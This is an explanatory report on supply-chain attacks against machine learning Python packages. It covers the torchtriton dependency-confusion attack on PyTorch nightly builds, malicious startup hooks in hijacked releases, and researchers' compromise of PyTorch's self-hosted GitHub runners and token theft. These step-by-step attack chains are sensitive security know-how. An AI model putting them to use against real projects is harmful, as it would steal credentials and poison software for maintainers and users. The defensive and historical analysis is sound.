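# Compromise of Machine Learning Packages and Build Pipelines

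## How machine learning software is built and delivered

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker alters a program that people choose to install, or one of its components, on the way from its developers to its users. The users' own installers then fetch the altered version, so the attacker doesn't need to break into each machine. Most machine learning code is in Python, and Python programmers share their work as packages, which are archives that hold a library's code, its name, its version number and a list of the other packages it needs. Installers download packages from a server called a package index, or registry. The main public index for Python is PyPI, the Python Package Index, which the nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs.

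A programmer's change goes through a build system, an upload and a package index before it reaches a user's machine. Since 2022, attackers have inserted malicious code into well-known machine learning packages at each of these points. Their methods are easier to understand once the normal process is clear.

### From a commit to an upload

A project keeps its source code in a repository, usually on GitHub, and each recorded change is called a commit. Outsiders cannot write to the repository, so someone who wants to fix a bug makes a personal copy (a fork), changes the copy, and asks the maintainers to accept the change. This request is called a fork pull request. Popular projects receive many of these, and their maintainers don't want to test each one by hand.

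Projects use a build pipeline, a set of automated steps, to test, build and publish their code. This is often called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, which a project controls through workflows, files in the repository that list what to run and which event (the trigger) starts the run. An older workflow from PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training neural networks, is typical. It runs when someone pushes code to a branch called "nightly" or tags a release candidate, and it builds Linux binaries of the framework's C++ library.

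A runner is the machine that executes a workflow. GitHub supplies hosted runners, and a project can also connect its own machines, called self-hosted runners. A runner is ephemeral if its operator destroys the machine after a single job. If the machine is reused, one job can leave behind a running process or an altered file that affects the next. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises against ever attaching self-hosted runners to a public repository, because anyone who can open a pull request from a fork may be able to run code on them.

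Runs also have access to credentials. GitHub gives each run a short-lived token for the repository, the GITHUB_TOKEN, and the project can add other secrets, such as cloud keys. The risk to these credentials depends largely on what triggers the run. OWASP explains that with the pull_request_target trigger, an outsider's pull request starts a workflow that has the target repository's secrets and a token that can write to it. If that workflow fetches and runs the outsider's code, the code can access the secrets. Many workflows also use a cache, which saves time by storing files for later runs to reuse. In cache poisoning, an attacker plants a file in the cache during an unimportant run, and a later run may include it in a release.

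The build turns source code into files for distribution. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* distinguishes source distributions, which the recipient may have to compile, from prebuilt wheels, which the installer only has to unpack. A pure Python package usually needs a single wheel, but a package with compiled parts needs one for every combination of Python version, operating system and processor type it supports.

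A person or an automated workflow then uploads the files to PyPI, which accepts them if they come with a valid credential for that project. The credential may be an API token, a stored secret that lets anyone who holds it upload files until the owner revokes it. The newer alternative, trusted publishing, uses a short-lived credential that PyPI issues to a workflow registered in advance. PyPI does not check in either case that the uploaded wheel matches the code in the repository. Inspecting the source on GitHub therefore does not confirm what is in the file that pip, the standard installer, will download.

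### From the index to a running program

PyPI's front page listed 928,990 projects and about 22.5 million files on 30 October 2026. It listed 843,286 projects in early July, and PyPI had 640,540 in May 2025. Growth since July averaged about 720 projects a day, consistent with the 700 to 800 new projects a day reported in PyPI's *Incident Report*, written after two attacks in spring 2026. Anyone can upload a package, and most scrutiny comes afterwards, from outside researchers who scan new packages and from users who report them.

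PyPI has very few staff for the load it handles. In August, PyPI (2026) reported traffic of about 13 billion requests a day, including downloads, and about 10 petabytes of package data. One and a half full-time employees handled development, maintenance and security reports, and one more handled support requests. PyPI also noted that AI agents now install many packages for people, whereas the designers of package registries had assumed that a person would type the command.

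A dependency is a package that another package needs. Before installing a package, the installer performs dependency resolution, the search for a set of versions that satisfies every package's requirements. PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026), the page for the 28 October release, shows that PyTorch requires exact versions of several NVIDIA libraries (9.26.0.51 of cuDNN, for instance) but accepts any version of the mathematics package sympy from 1.13.3 upwards and any version of a small utility called filelock. On a fresh install, an open-ended requirement normally brings in the newest release that fits, even if it was published ten minutes earlier. A lock file lists exact versions with checksums so that repeated installs fetch the same files.

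Pip then downloads a wheel that suits the machine and unpacks it into site-packages, a folder where Python looks for libraries. If no wheel fits, pip falls back to the source distribution and builds the package on the user's computer. Finally, a program loads the package with an import statement.

### When package code runs

A package can run code during installation, before any program uses it. If the installer has to build the package from source, it executes build instructions that the package's author wrote, typically in a file called setup.py. Installing a wheel does not run the package's code, so an attacker who wants code to run at install can publish only a source distribution, which pip builds when it finds no wheel.

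When a program imports a package, Python runs the package's code, starting with a file called \_\_init\_\_.py. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026), a paper on detecting malware with language-model agents, cites an earlier study in which 87.6 percent of malicious PyPI packages ran their payload at install or import.

Recent attackers have preferred a third moment to run their code, which is every time Python starts. Whatever program it is about to run, the interpreter first processes certain configuration files, including .pth files in site-packages and a module called sitecustomize.py. Both have legitimate uses. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found both in one hijacked release of October 2026, with the credential stealer in the .pth file and the backdoor in sitecustomize.py. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed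 the same startup hooks for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. The following month, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, attackers pushed two malicious versions of that package in roughly half an hour, and these also ran at every Python start.

A startup hook needs no import, so someone who received the package only as a dependency of a dependency, and never calls it, still runs the attacker's code the next time any Python program starts in that environment. Tools designed for older attack methods may also miss the hook. Toda and Mori limited their detector to setup.py, \_\_init\_\_.py and the Python files that \_\_init\_\_.py imports, which was reasonable given the 87.6 percent but excludes .pth files.

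### What sets machine learning projects apart

All of this applies to any Python software. Machine learning projects differ first in the size of their builds, which contain large amounts of compiled code for graphics processors (GPUs), mostly written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on its chips. The torch 2.15.0 release on PyPI has no source distribution and consists of 28 wheels, one for each pairing of seven Python variants with four platforms. The wheels for ordinary Linux machines are about 514 MiB each, and all 28 total about 8.4 GiB. On PyPI's list of the largest projects in August 2026, the top three were all versions of TensorFlow, Google's framework, and together took up 1.6 terabytes.

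Long builds and specialised hardware push projects towards practices that security guides discourage. The developers of vLLM, an engine for running language models, warn that a build against a new PyTorch or CUDA version can take more than five hours when their shared cache is empty. OWASP recommends switching off all caching in release workflows, which is easier for a small library than for vLLM. GitHub's standard runners have no GPU, and a project that supports both AMD and NVIDIA chips has to test on both. An older guide to PyTorch's build system describes self-hosted runners, most of them on Amazon's cloud, with the machines for ROCm (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) elsewhere. PyTorch would probably have had to give up some of its tests to follow the rule against self-hosted runners on public repositories.

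GPU support also explains why machine learning users often install from more than one index. A wheel's file name records the Python version, operating system and processor type, but has no standard place for the CUDA version. PyTorch therefore distributes builds for different CUDA versions through its own server, download.pytorch.org, alongside PyPI. The available versions keep changing. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced that the project would stop publishing wheels for CUDA 12.6 from release 2.15, so owners of three older generations of NVIDIA chips would have to compile the framework themselves. An installer that consults two indexes may find the same package name on both, so it needs a rule for choosing between them.

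The same notice scheduled the removal from nightly builds for 7 September, seven weeks before the release. A nightly build is an automatic daily build of unreleased code, offered for testing. Developers who want a new feature early, or need to know whether the next release will break their own project, routinely install nightly builds, which by design contain code that almost nobody has run yet.

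Machine learning software often has wide and deep dependency trees. PyPI Stats' *vllm* page lists more than 40 packages that version 0.12.0 of vLLM requires directly, and each of those has its own requirements. Many packages also depend on the same libraries. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, counted 6,944 packages that depend on torch. Willison (2026) relayed Daniel Hnyk's count that 2,337 packages depended in March 2026 on LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single interface to many model providers. Every package in such a tree has its own maintainers, whom most users could not name and who have their own upload rights.

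Download counts give some idea of how far a bad release might spread. In June 2026, the *transformers* page on pepy, a site that republishes PyPI's download records, showed 149.6 million downloads in 30 days for Hugging Face's model library Transformers. pepy's *torch* page showed 86.8 million that month and its *tensorflow* page 21.0 million, while its *litellm* page showed 97.0 million in mid-November. These figures count download events rather than users, as pepy's *The Python download index* explains, and build pipelines that reinstall everything on each run produce many of these events. Counts also depend on the method. PyPI Stats' *transformers* page gave 124.6 million for a month in spring 2026. Part of the gap may be due to PyPI Stats excluding known mirrors, which are servers that copy the whole index, but the two periods also differ.

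Attackers who compromise machine learning software often gain valuable access. A machine that runs LiteLLM normally holds keys to paid model services, because the library's purpose is to connect to them. Training jobs need access to cloud storage and rented GPUs. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that the stealer in Microsoft's package targeted credentials for Azure (Microsoft's cloud) and GitHub Actions. The GitHub credentials matter most here because they can give an attacker access to another project's build pipeline.

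### Compromised packages, vulnerable packages and malicious model files

A compromised package contains code that someone added to do harm, while a vulnerable package contains an unintentional flaw that an attacker still has to find a way to trigger. Ecosyste.ms lists several such flaws in Transformers, including unsafe handling of untrusted data and a function that a crafted input can make extremely slow. None of them means that an outsider tampered with the library.

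The standard advice for a vulnerability is to update promptly, but when a package is compromised, the people who update promptly are the ones harmed. Updating again afterwards does not protect keys that have already been stolen.

Model weights, the numbers a network has learned, are distributed as data files, usually through model-sharing sites rather than a package index. Some older file formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the weights. PyTorch's 2.13 release notes list the absence of this risk as one reason that safetensors, a newer format, has been widely adopted. A hijacked package can still harm users who load only safe model formats, and signing packages does not protect them from a malicious model they download separately.

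### Four openings for an attacker

PyPI's own division of malware is between new packages, most of them lookalikes or bait, and hostile code injected into packages already in wide use. For tracing causes it helps to divide more finely, by what the attacker exploits:

- Which index answers for a name. In dependency confusion, a public package takes the place of a private or separately hosted one of the same name. This is how a false copy of torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch's nightly builds, reached users in December 2022.
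- What code enters the build. An outsider gets code to run on a runner, or a poisoned file into a cache, and the project's own pipeline then publishes the result under its real name, as happened to the image-recognition package Ultralytics in December 2024.
- Who holds the right to upload. With a stolen token an attacker can skip the repository and the build altogether and send files straight to PyPI, as in the LiteLLM attack of March 2026.
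- What name the user types. Typosquatting means publishing a package under a name easily mistaken for a known one. It requires no access to anyone's systems, only a victim, or a victim's coding agent, who asks for the wrong thing.

Attackers combine these weaknesses. According to PyPI, a compromised copy of the security scanner Trivy entered a pipeline and leaked the token that let attackers upload malicious releases of LiteLLM in March. Those releases then collected credentials from the machines that installed them, and attackers could use any PyPI or GitHub tokens among those credentials in the next attack.

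## Dependency confusion and the torchtriton attack on PyTorch

In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker learns the name of a package that a company or project hosts on its own server, then publishes a different package under that name on a public index. Installers that check both sources may then choose the public package.

Security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique widely known in February 2021. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts that Birsan noticed names in the dependency list of a public PayPal project that did not exist on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, because they belonged to PayPal's internal packages. Birsan found that if someone published packages with the same names on npm, installers would often take the public copies. Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that Birsan used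 the method to get into 35 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. The method worked against installers for JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

Unlike typosquatting, dependency confusion can give the victim the wrong package even when the requested name is correct. Often the victim never typed the name, because the package is a dependency of something else. The attacker needs only a name that nobody has claimed on the public index, not a password or access to the private server. In *PEP 708*, a proposal to change Python's packaging standards, Stufft (2023) attributes the problem to Python package names not being globally unique. Each index has its own set of names, but installers usually merge the sets as if there were only one.

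### How pip chooses between two indexes

pip's `--index-url` setting names the main package index, which is PyPI by default, and `--extra-index-url` adds further indexes. According to pip's documentation, none of these locations has priority. pip checks them all and takes the best match by version number. According to Stufft, pip lists every file on every index, discards those that fail a checksum the user has recorded, then those built for another platform or Python version, and picks the best of the rest regardless of which index it came from.

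Suppose a company keeps a package called acme-kernels on its own server, and its programmers add that server as an extra index alongside PyPI. The version numbers below are invented.

| Version the program requires | On the company's server | On PyPI | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1.4.0 | nothing | the company's 1.4.0 |
| any | 1.4.0 | 0.1.0 | the company's 1.4.0 |
| any | 1.4.0 | 99.0.0 | the stranger's 99.0.0 |
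| below 2.0 | 1.4.0 | 1.9.9 | the stranger's 1.9.9 |
| exactly 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 | either one |

Anyone can number the first release of a package 99.0.0. If a project sets a maximum version, an attacker can choose a number within that limit. If it specifies an exact version, the attacker can publish the same one, and according to its documentation, pip treats copies of the same version from different sources as interchangeable.

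Local version labels, such as the suffix in 1.4.0+gpu, can help a little. *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a later proposal about multiple indexes, points out that PyPI refuses versions with these labels and that installers rank a labelled build above the plain version. Installers would therefore choose the company's 1.4.0+gpu over a stranger's 1.4.0, but not over a stranger's 1.4.1. Nightly builds are less protected if they carry development version numbers, because a development build ranks below the finished release of the same number.

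After the December 2022 attack, PyTorch (2022) explained that its users had received the wrong package because "the PyPI index takes precedence". This misdescribes pip's rule. The documentation that contradicts it dates from 2026, but the rule is older. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, had already warned that pip consults both registries and installs the highest version, and Stufft described the same behaviour two months after the attack. PyTorch was describing the outcome in this case, where the fake package presumably had a higher version number than the real one, or the same number, though PyTorch's notice does not give it. Someone who believed that PyPI takes precedence might try to fix the problem by swapping the two indexes, but pip would still choose by version number.

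### The attack of December 2022

Triton is a language and compiler for GPU code. In late 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a version of Triton that PyTorch hosted on its own server under the name torchtriton. Stufft notes that PyTorch designed this server for use alongside PyPI, and that nobody had claimed the name torchtriton on PyPI.

Sophos' *PyTorch*, an analysis of the malware, reports that the domain that would receive the stolen data was registered on 21 December. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed PyTorch's Linux nightly build with pip received a malicious torchtriton package that an outsider had uploaded to PyPI. The PyTorch team learned of the attack at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December and published a warning the next day. The attack did not affect users of stable releases, which did not depend on the package.

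When the danger ended is less clear. Sophos says a harmless replacement was on PyPI from 08:38 UTC on 30 December, eight hours before PyTorch says it knew of the problem. A time-zone error may explain the discrepancy, since 08:38 in California is 16:38 UTC. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* found that the developers had removed the dependency from the source code at 22:49 UTC.

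The fake package contained a malicious program that, according to PyTorch, collected the machine's name, the user's name, the current folder, the machine's name server addresses and all environment variables (settings that programs read when they start). It also read the system's lists of known hosts and user accounts, the user's Git (version-control tool) configuration, everything in the SSH key folder, and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes.

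That limit excluded datasets and model weights, but almost any key, configuration file or source file would fit under it. Developers often put cloud passwords and access tokens in environment variables. SSH keys let their holder log in to other machines, and Sophos observes that many developers leave some of their keys unencrypted so that scripts can use them. The people most likely to install nightly builds include developers of PyTorch and of products based on it, some of whom can log in to their employers' build and production servers.

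The program sent the data out through DNS, the system that translates host names into network addresses. Sophos found that it compressed and encrypted the data, encoded the result as letters and digits, and split it into pieces that could serve as host names under the uploader's domain. The infected machine then looked up each of these names. DNS forwards such queries to the server responsible for the domain, so the uploader only had to record them to collect the data. Networks that strictly filter web traffic sometimes leave DNS unfiltered.

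DNS carries little data at a time. Many networks limit a DNS packet to 512 bytes, so without compression, a file near the program's size limit would take almost 200 lookups even if every packet were full. Sophos guesses that this is why the program was limited to 1,000 small files and targeted the SSH keys.

PyTorch called the queries encrypted, but Sophos prefers "obfuscated" because the encryption key was hardcoded in the program. Anyone with a copy of the program and a record of a victim's queries, not just the uploader, could decode the stolen files.

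### Downloads are not victims

The malicious program ran when something imported triton, not when the fake package was installed. PyTorch said that importing triton "requires explicit code to do" and did not happen by default, which implies that importing PyTorch alone would not run the program. But a forum user pointed out that a major reason to try the nightly builds at the time was TorchDynamo, part of the new compiler planned for PyTorch 2.0. That compiler generates Triton code for GPUs, so people who tried the new feature on a GPU probably triggered the malware.

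The usual download count for the malicious package is 2,386, as reported in Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season*. SC Media reports "more than 2,300", citing the news site BleepingComputer. iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack* cites the security company Snyk's average of just over 2,700 downloads a week. A weekly average means little for a package that had been on PyPI for about a week, and Snyk's figure may include downloads of the harmless replacement.

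These download counts could overstate or understate the number of affected machines. Someone who downloaded the package but never imported triton lost no data, and automated builds inflate the count, as they do for any PyPI package. But pip caches downloaded files and may reuse them, which is presumably why PyTorch told users to clear the cache as well as uninstall the package. One download can also end up in a system image that many machines run. The number of machines that sent out data, which only the uploader could have counted, was probably well below 2,386.

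### The uploader's claim to be a researcher

The uploader said from the start that the fake package was research. On its PyPI page, they wrote that it was not the real torchtriton and was meant to find dependency confusion vulnerabilities. In a notice on the receiving domain, they said that the script sent metadata, such as the host name and current folder, and promised to delete this data after identifying and informing the vulnerable companies.

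In a statement of 1 January 2023, which SC Media reprinted, the uploader apologised for taking too much. They said they had reported the flaw to Facebook on 29 December, filed reports with other affected companies, offered to hand over the PyPI name, and deleted all the data. The cloud security company Wiz (2022) records the uploader's denial of malicious intent and the claimed deletion in its entry on the incident.

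Parts of this account are believable. A thief has little reason to label the package a fake or send the victims bug reports. PyTorch's move from Meta, Facebook's parent company, to the Linux Foundation in late 2022 might also explain why a report to Facebook on the 29th led to a public warning only on the 31st.

The data taken is much harder to excuse. According to the notice, the program would collect metadata, but it uploaded private keys and the contents of files. The uploader explained that in earlier investigations the host name, user name and folder had often not been enough to identify the company. That might justify reading the Git configuration, which usually contains a name and an email address, but it doesn't explain taking SSH keys or a thousand files from the home directory. The uploader also didn't need five days of installations to show that the attack worked, since the first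 successful one would have been enough.

Security researchers disagreed about how to describe the incident. Yotam Perkal of the security company Rezilion told SC Media that it was not malicious but crossed the ethical limits of research. Tzachi Zornstain of Checkmarx wrote that taking SSH keys was not acceptable behaviour for a researcher, and that calling oneself a researcher did not give one permission to do it. Perkal may well be right about the motive, but victims had no way to check that the uploader had deleted the keys or that nobody else had recorded them in transit. Sophos advised anyone who suspected an infection to replace their SSH keys immediately.

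### Reserving the name and using one index

PyTorch withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and put a placeholder package on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. It also asked PyPI to hand over the old name. Someone replying in the forum thread called placeholders the common approach and said NVIDIA used them for its CUDA packages.

A placeholder is easy to register and protects every user, whichever installer they use. But it protects only one name, so a project has to remember to reserve each new name before shipping anything that depends on it. PyPI may also refuse a name that is too generic, or someone may already have it. Stufft considered requiring every project to register on the default index but rejected the idea, partly because two unrelated packages can share a name by accident. An installer would then treat them as one project,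 and the stranger who owned the public name would not know that other people's security depended on it.

The other immediate remedy is to consult only one index. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, in its entry on Birsan's 2021 findings, mentions replacing `--extra-index-url` with `--index-url`, which makes pip use the private server instead of PyPI, so that command cannot install a fake from PyPI. The command on PyTorch's *Get Started* page, shown for release 2.7.0, now uses `--index-url` to point pip at PyTorch's server. PyTorch's *Install Instructions* for torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models, do the same for nightly builds and then install torchtune itself from PyPI with a separate command.

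The official commands no longer leave the gap that the torchtriton uploader used, provided that people run them as written on a machine with no other indexes configured. Pip also reads extra indexes from an environment variable, so if a company has set one for its private packages, pip will still merge two indexes. The same happens when a project adds PyTorch's server as an extra index to get PyTorch's special builds and ordinary PyPI packages from a single requirements file. The pip manual warns that using an extra index for packages that are not on the main index is unsafe because it allows dependency confusion.

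### Changing the installer's rule

Sarahan calls pip's behaviour "version priority", meaning that pip merges all the indexes and then takes the best version. Under "index priority", the installer goes through the indexes in order and moves on only when the current one has nothing suitable.

Astral's installer uv applies a strict form of index priority by default. *Package indexes*, from Astral's documentation, explains that uv stops at the first index that has the package name, ignores newer versions elsewhere, and always searches the default index, normally PyPI, last. With PyTorch's nightly server listed as an additional index, uv would have found the real torchtriton there and ignored the one on PyPI. Astral cites the torchtriton attack as its example of what the rule is meant to prevent.

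The rule can cause problems, though, because PyTorch's server also carries copies of common packages, and these may be out of date. In *uv*, a guide to installing PyTorch, Arampatzis shows a project that needs version 2.4.4 of the numerical library NumPy. PyTorch's server had nothing newer than 2.4.3, and uv failed with an error instead of looking elsewhere. Arampatzis tells readers to switch to the "unsafe-best-match" setting, which removes the error by restoring pip's behaviour but also restores the risk of dependency confusion.

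A safer option is to tell uv to take only certain named packages from PyTorch's server and everything else, including NumPy, from PyPI. But the list has to include every package that exists only on PyTorch's server. Under the conditions of December 2022, if a user had listed torch but forgotten torchtriton, uv would have downloaded the fake torchtriton from PyPI. Many people can avoid using a second index because, according to Astral's PyTorch guide, PyPI has Linux GPU builds for one version of CUDA.

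PEP 708, Stufft's proposal, would have protected even users who configured nothing. An installer that found the same name on two indexes would stop with an error unless the indexes showed that both copies belonged to the same project. The operator of a supplementary index could declare that its package extended one hosted elsewhere. Alternatively, a project's owner could list all of its locations, and the installer would accept the list only if every location gave the same one. An attacker could claim on PyPI that a package was also hosted on PyTorch's server, but PyTorch's server would not confirm the claim. The nightly installations of December 2022 would have failed with an error instead of installing the malicious package.

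Stufft had considered index priority and rejected it, because Python's packaging developers had spent more than 15 years telling users that the order of indexes did not matter, and a user who got the order wrong would receive the wrong package with no warning.

PEP 708 won provisional acceptance in 2023, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip all implemented it. Only PyPI did. Paul Moore, who was responsible for the decision, rejected the PEP in the discussion *Proposal* (Moore, 2026) and called the lack of interest a social problem more than a technical one. Installers and indexes each had no reason to support the scheme until the other did. A PyPI administrator reported in the same discussion that project owners had made 880 entries in the new PEP 708 field, of which 813 pointed to their source code repositories and 13 to another index, seven of them from one user.

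Moore hoped that index priority would be a better way forward and said that pip planned to add it. Pip had not done so as of summer 2026. Its July documentation lists no such option, and Sarahan's proposal, *PEP 766*, was still a draft in August. That month, a list of gaps in Python's packaging standards on snarky.ca described index priority as "a lot of work for pip". One participant in the discussion of *PEP 766* argued that a single accepted rule in standard tools would make installation safer for PyTorch's users and spare projects that run their own index from supporting several conflicting rules.

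*Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion* (Ashutosh0x, 2026), an outside contributor's request to pip, proposed an optional setting that stops at the first index with a match and leaves the present behaviour as the default. The request was still open in February. The setting would search the main index before the extra ones, which is a serious weakness for anyone who keeps PyPI as the main index and adds a private server. Pip would install a fake package from PyPI even if it had a lower version number than the real one. One of pip's maintainers asked how the order compared with uv's, which puts PyPI last.

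Torchtriton remains the standard example of dependency confusion in machine learning. The best-known later attacks on machine learning packages, on Ultralytics in 2024 and LiteLLM in 2026, used other methods. The lack of a well-known repeat is weak evidence that none has occurred, because dependency confusion mostly exploits package names that exist only inside a company. The public knows about Birsan's 35 targets because he published the results.

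## Outside code on a project's own build machines: PyTorch and TensorFlow

In the summer of 2023, two security researchers entered PyTorch's own systems, which the torchtriton uploader never did. John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, who worked for the security company Praetorian, ran their code on PyTorch's build machines and collected credentials that could be used to alter its source code and releases. They began by correcting a typo from an ordinary GitHub account. They wanted a bug bounty and didn't tamper with any software that people install, but a hostile outsider could have used the same method.

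### How an outsider gets onto a build machine

Testing an outsider's proposed change means running a stranger's code. The risk is fairly small on a machine that GitHub supplies. Houwing (2026) explains in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that under the ordinary pull_request trigger, a fork's workflow gets no secrets, and its token can only read the repository. GitHub destroys the machine when the job ends.

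Self-hosted runners are riskier because, by default, any workflow in a public repository, including one started by a fork pull request, can use any self-hosted runner attached to that repository. Khan adds in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* that GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge of the fork and the project's own branch. An outsider can therefore edit the file to select a machine that the project normally uses only for its own jobs.

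A maintainer may have to approve the run first. GitHub lets a project require approval for first-time contributors who are also new to GitHub, for all first-time contributors (the default), or for all outsiders. It introduced approval for first-time contributors in April 2021 and added further settings that July after maintainers asked for more control (GitHub, 2021). Under the default, a person with one merged change, however small, counts as a contributor, and their later pull requests run without approval.

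The last requirement is a persistent runner, one that the project reuses. GitHub's standard setup steps produce this kind. An outsider's job can leave a program on it that waits for one of the project's own jobs, such as a nightly build, which may have secrets and a token that can write to the repository.

Each setting has a reasonable purpose. Reusing a machine saves the time needed to prepare a new one, requiring approval only for newcomers saves maintainers many clicks, and some automated jobs need to write to the repository. The settings are dangerous together because GitHub limits access separately for each run, but successive runs share a machine. In its 2021 documentation, GitHub acknowledged that people could alter workflows in a fork for abusive purposes, but called this an "annoyance" because forks had no access to secrets. Although the fork's own run had no such access, the next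 job on the same machine might well have it.

A project can interrupt the attack at several points. *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*, Praetorian's published version of the researchers' report to Google, recommends requiring approval for all outsiders, using ephemeral machines, and limiting self-hosted runners to named workflows from a protected branch (one that restricts who can change it). No single measure blocks everything the attacker can do.

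| The project's only change | What an outsider with one merged typo fix can still do |
|---|---|
| Require approval for every outsider's pull request | Run code if a maintainer approves the request without spotting the harmful part |
| Destroy the machine after each job | Use its processors, and any network or cloud access it has, for the length of one job |
| Give later jobs read-only tokens and no secrets | Stay on the machine and interfere with later builds |
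| Accept only named workflows from a protected branch | Run code through those workflows, if they test outsiders' proposals |

GitHub's documentation has recommended self-hosted runners only for private repositories since GitHub first offered them, but Khan points out that people who add a runner see no prominent warning and may never read the documentation. GitHub's own runner-images repository was exposed from February to 25 July 2023, when it had a persistent runner and the default approval setting. Khan gained access after making a one-character correction, stayed on one machine for five days and earned a $20,000 bounty.

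That repository holds the source code for the system images that GitHub's hosted runners start from, so the weakness potentially affected projects that had followed the advice to avoid self-hosted runners. Khan concluded that an attacker could have merged code into the repository's main branch. Only GitHub knows whether it had a later check that would have stopped a malicious image from going into use.

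### PyTorch: from a typo to the release storage

Stawinski and Khan found most of what they needed in PyTorch's public build logs. Gato, a search tool that Praetorian had released, identified several self-hosted runners that PyTorch reused from job to job, including machines for testing on AMD chips. Past pull requests showed that earlier contributors' workflows had run without approval, so PyTorch was probably using GitHub's default setting. The researchers became contributors themselves when PyTorch merged their correction of a typo in a documentation file.

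They then submitted a draft pull request with an altered workflow, which ran their code on three of PyTorch's machines. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that they kept their access by installing their own self-hosted runner alongside PyTorch's. The runner was GitHub's official program and communicated with GitHub's servers, as the existing one did, so security software was unlikely to flag it. They had full administrator rights on one of the AMD machines.

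The pull request's run had little access, so the researchers waited for one of PyTorch's jobs to run on the same machine. That job had a GITHUB_TOKEN with broad rights to change the repository, and they copied it while the job was running. The token expired when the job ended, but PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour, so they could always copy another. They used the token to delete the logs of their own runs. As proof of access, they also added Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release on GitHub, and they could have attached a malicious file to the release just as easily.

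PyTorch used more powerful credentials in a weekly workflow that the researchers could not reach directly, because it ran on one of GitHub's machines. But the workflow called a script from the repository. With a stolen job token, the researchers could create a branch, change the script there and start the workflow on that branch. The changed script gave them two personal access tokens, which are stored credentials, for GitHub accounts that PyTorch's bots used. The clean hosted machine did not protect these tokens, because the workflow supplied its secrets to whatever version of the script the branch contained.

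According to SecurityWeek, the secrets gave access to over 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, including many private ones, with administrator rights over several. PyTorch restricted changes to its main branch, but Stawinski believed an attacker could have satisfied the rules by using one bot account to submit a change, a second to approve it and a third to merge it. The researchers didn't try this, though existing pull requests suggested it would work. Requiring approval from a second account adds little security when an attacker can steal both accounts' credentials from the same workflow.

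The researchers obtained keys to PyTorch's Amazon cloud storage in a similar way and confirmed that they could write to the area that held its release files. They did not know which download services used those files, so they had not proved that a malicious wheel placed there would have reached someone who ran an ordinary install command.

Stawinski and Khan submitted their report to Meta's bug bounty programme on 9 August 2023. Meta passed it to the product team the next day and had no update when they asked in September. On 16 October, Meta said it considered the problem mitigated, and they replied the same day that they did not think it was fully mitigated. On 15 December, after several more messages, Meta paid them $5,000 plus 10 percent for the delay. Earlier that year it had paid more, $10,000, to another researcher, Marcus Young, who ran code on a single PyTorch runner but did not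 go on to collect credentials as they did. PyTorch therefore already knew that outsiders could reach its runners.

SecurityWeek reports that Khan and Stawinski identified thousands of repositories besides PyTorch's that were open to the same attack. In the summary of a later talk, Praetorian mentions dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in bounties.

### TensorFlow: the same route on paper

On 1 August 2023, eight days before the PyTorch report, the researchers sent Google an analysis of a similar way to attack TensorFlow. They had not tried the attack because TensorFlow was prominent and trying it could have disrupted Google's systems.

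They worked from public records. Gato had found a self-hosted runner that built TensorFlow for Linux on ARM processors. The same machine name appeared in several runs, and one workflow included a step to stop containers (isolated environments for running programs) left over from earlier jobs. The machine therefore clearly persisted between jobs. A pull request from a previous contributor had run there without approval. Another job on that machine had a token that could be used to write to the repository and replace files on TensorFlow's GitHub release page.

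TensorFlow also used this machine for the job that uploaded its ARM wheels to PyPI, which required an upload token. An attacker already on the machine could have waited for the job to run, taken the token and published a malicious wheel under TensorFlow's name. In principle, this was a more direct route to users than the one Stawinski and Khan took at PyTorch, where they gained access to file storage but never established who downloaded the files.

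At PyTorch, the researchers held working credentials, listed what those credentials gave access to and altered a release title. At TensorFlow, they established how Google had configured the project and inferred the rest. Logs can show that a stranger's code and an upload token would be on the same machine, but not whether Google monitored that machine, whether a firewall would have blocked the stolen data or how many projects the PyPI token covered. Real attempts also go wrong in ways that a written plan leaves out. In GitHub's repository, for example, Khan accidentally installed the program in a folder that the next build cleaned, and lost access to one of the machines.

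But the logs were good evidence of the configuration, which was what Google needed to fix. Google accepted the report as a critical supply-chain problem on 14 August and changed the approval setting that month, but it did not close the last related ticket until 20 December.

Testing the attack on PyTorch created its own risks, because for a while two outsiders held credentials for private repositories and had erased some of the records of their activity. They were more careful than the torchtriton uploader, since they took nothing from users' computers and encrypted the stolen GitHub tokens with a key that only they held. PyTorch still had to trust their account of what they had done.

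Stawinski went this far because earlier reports about control of a build machine had often drawn unclear responses, and he wanted PyTorch to take this one seriously. The outcome doesn't support his reasoning, though two cases are too few to settle the question. Google fixed its problem within weeks based on an analysis, while Meta had a full demonstration and took two months to announce a fix that the researchers disputed. How each company handled reports probably mattered more than the kind of proof it received.

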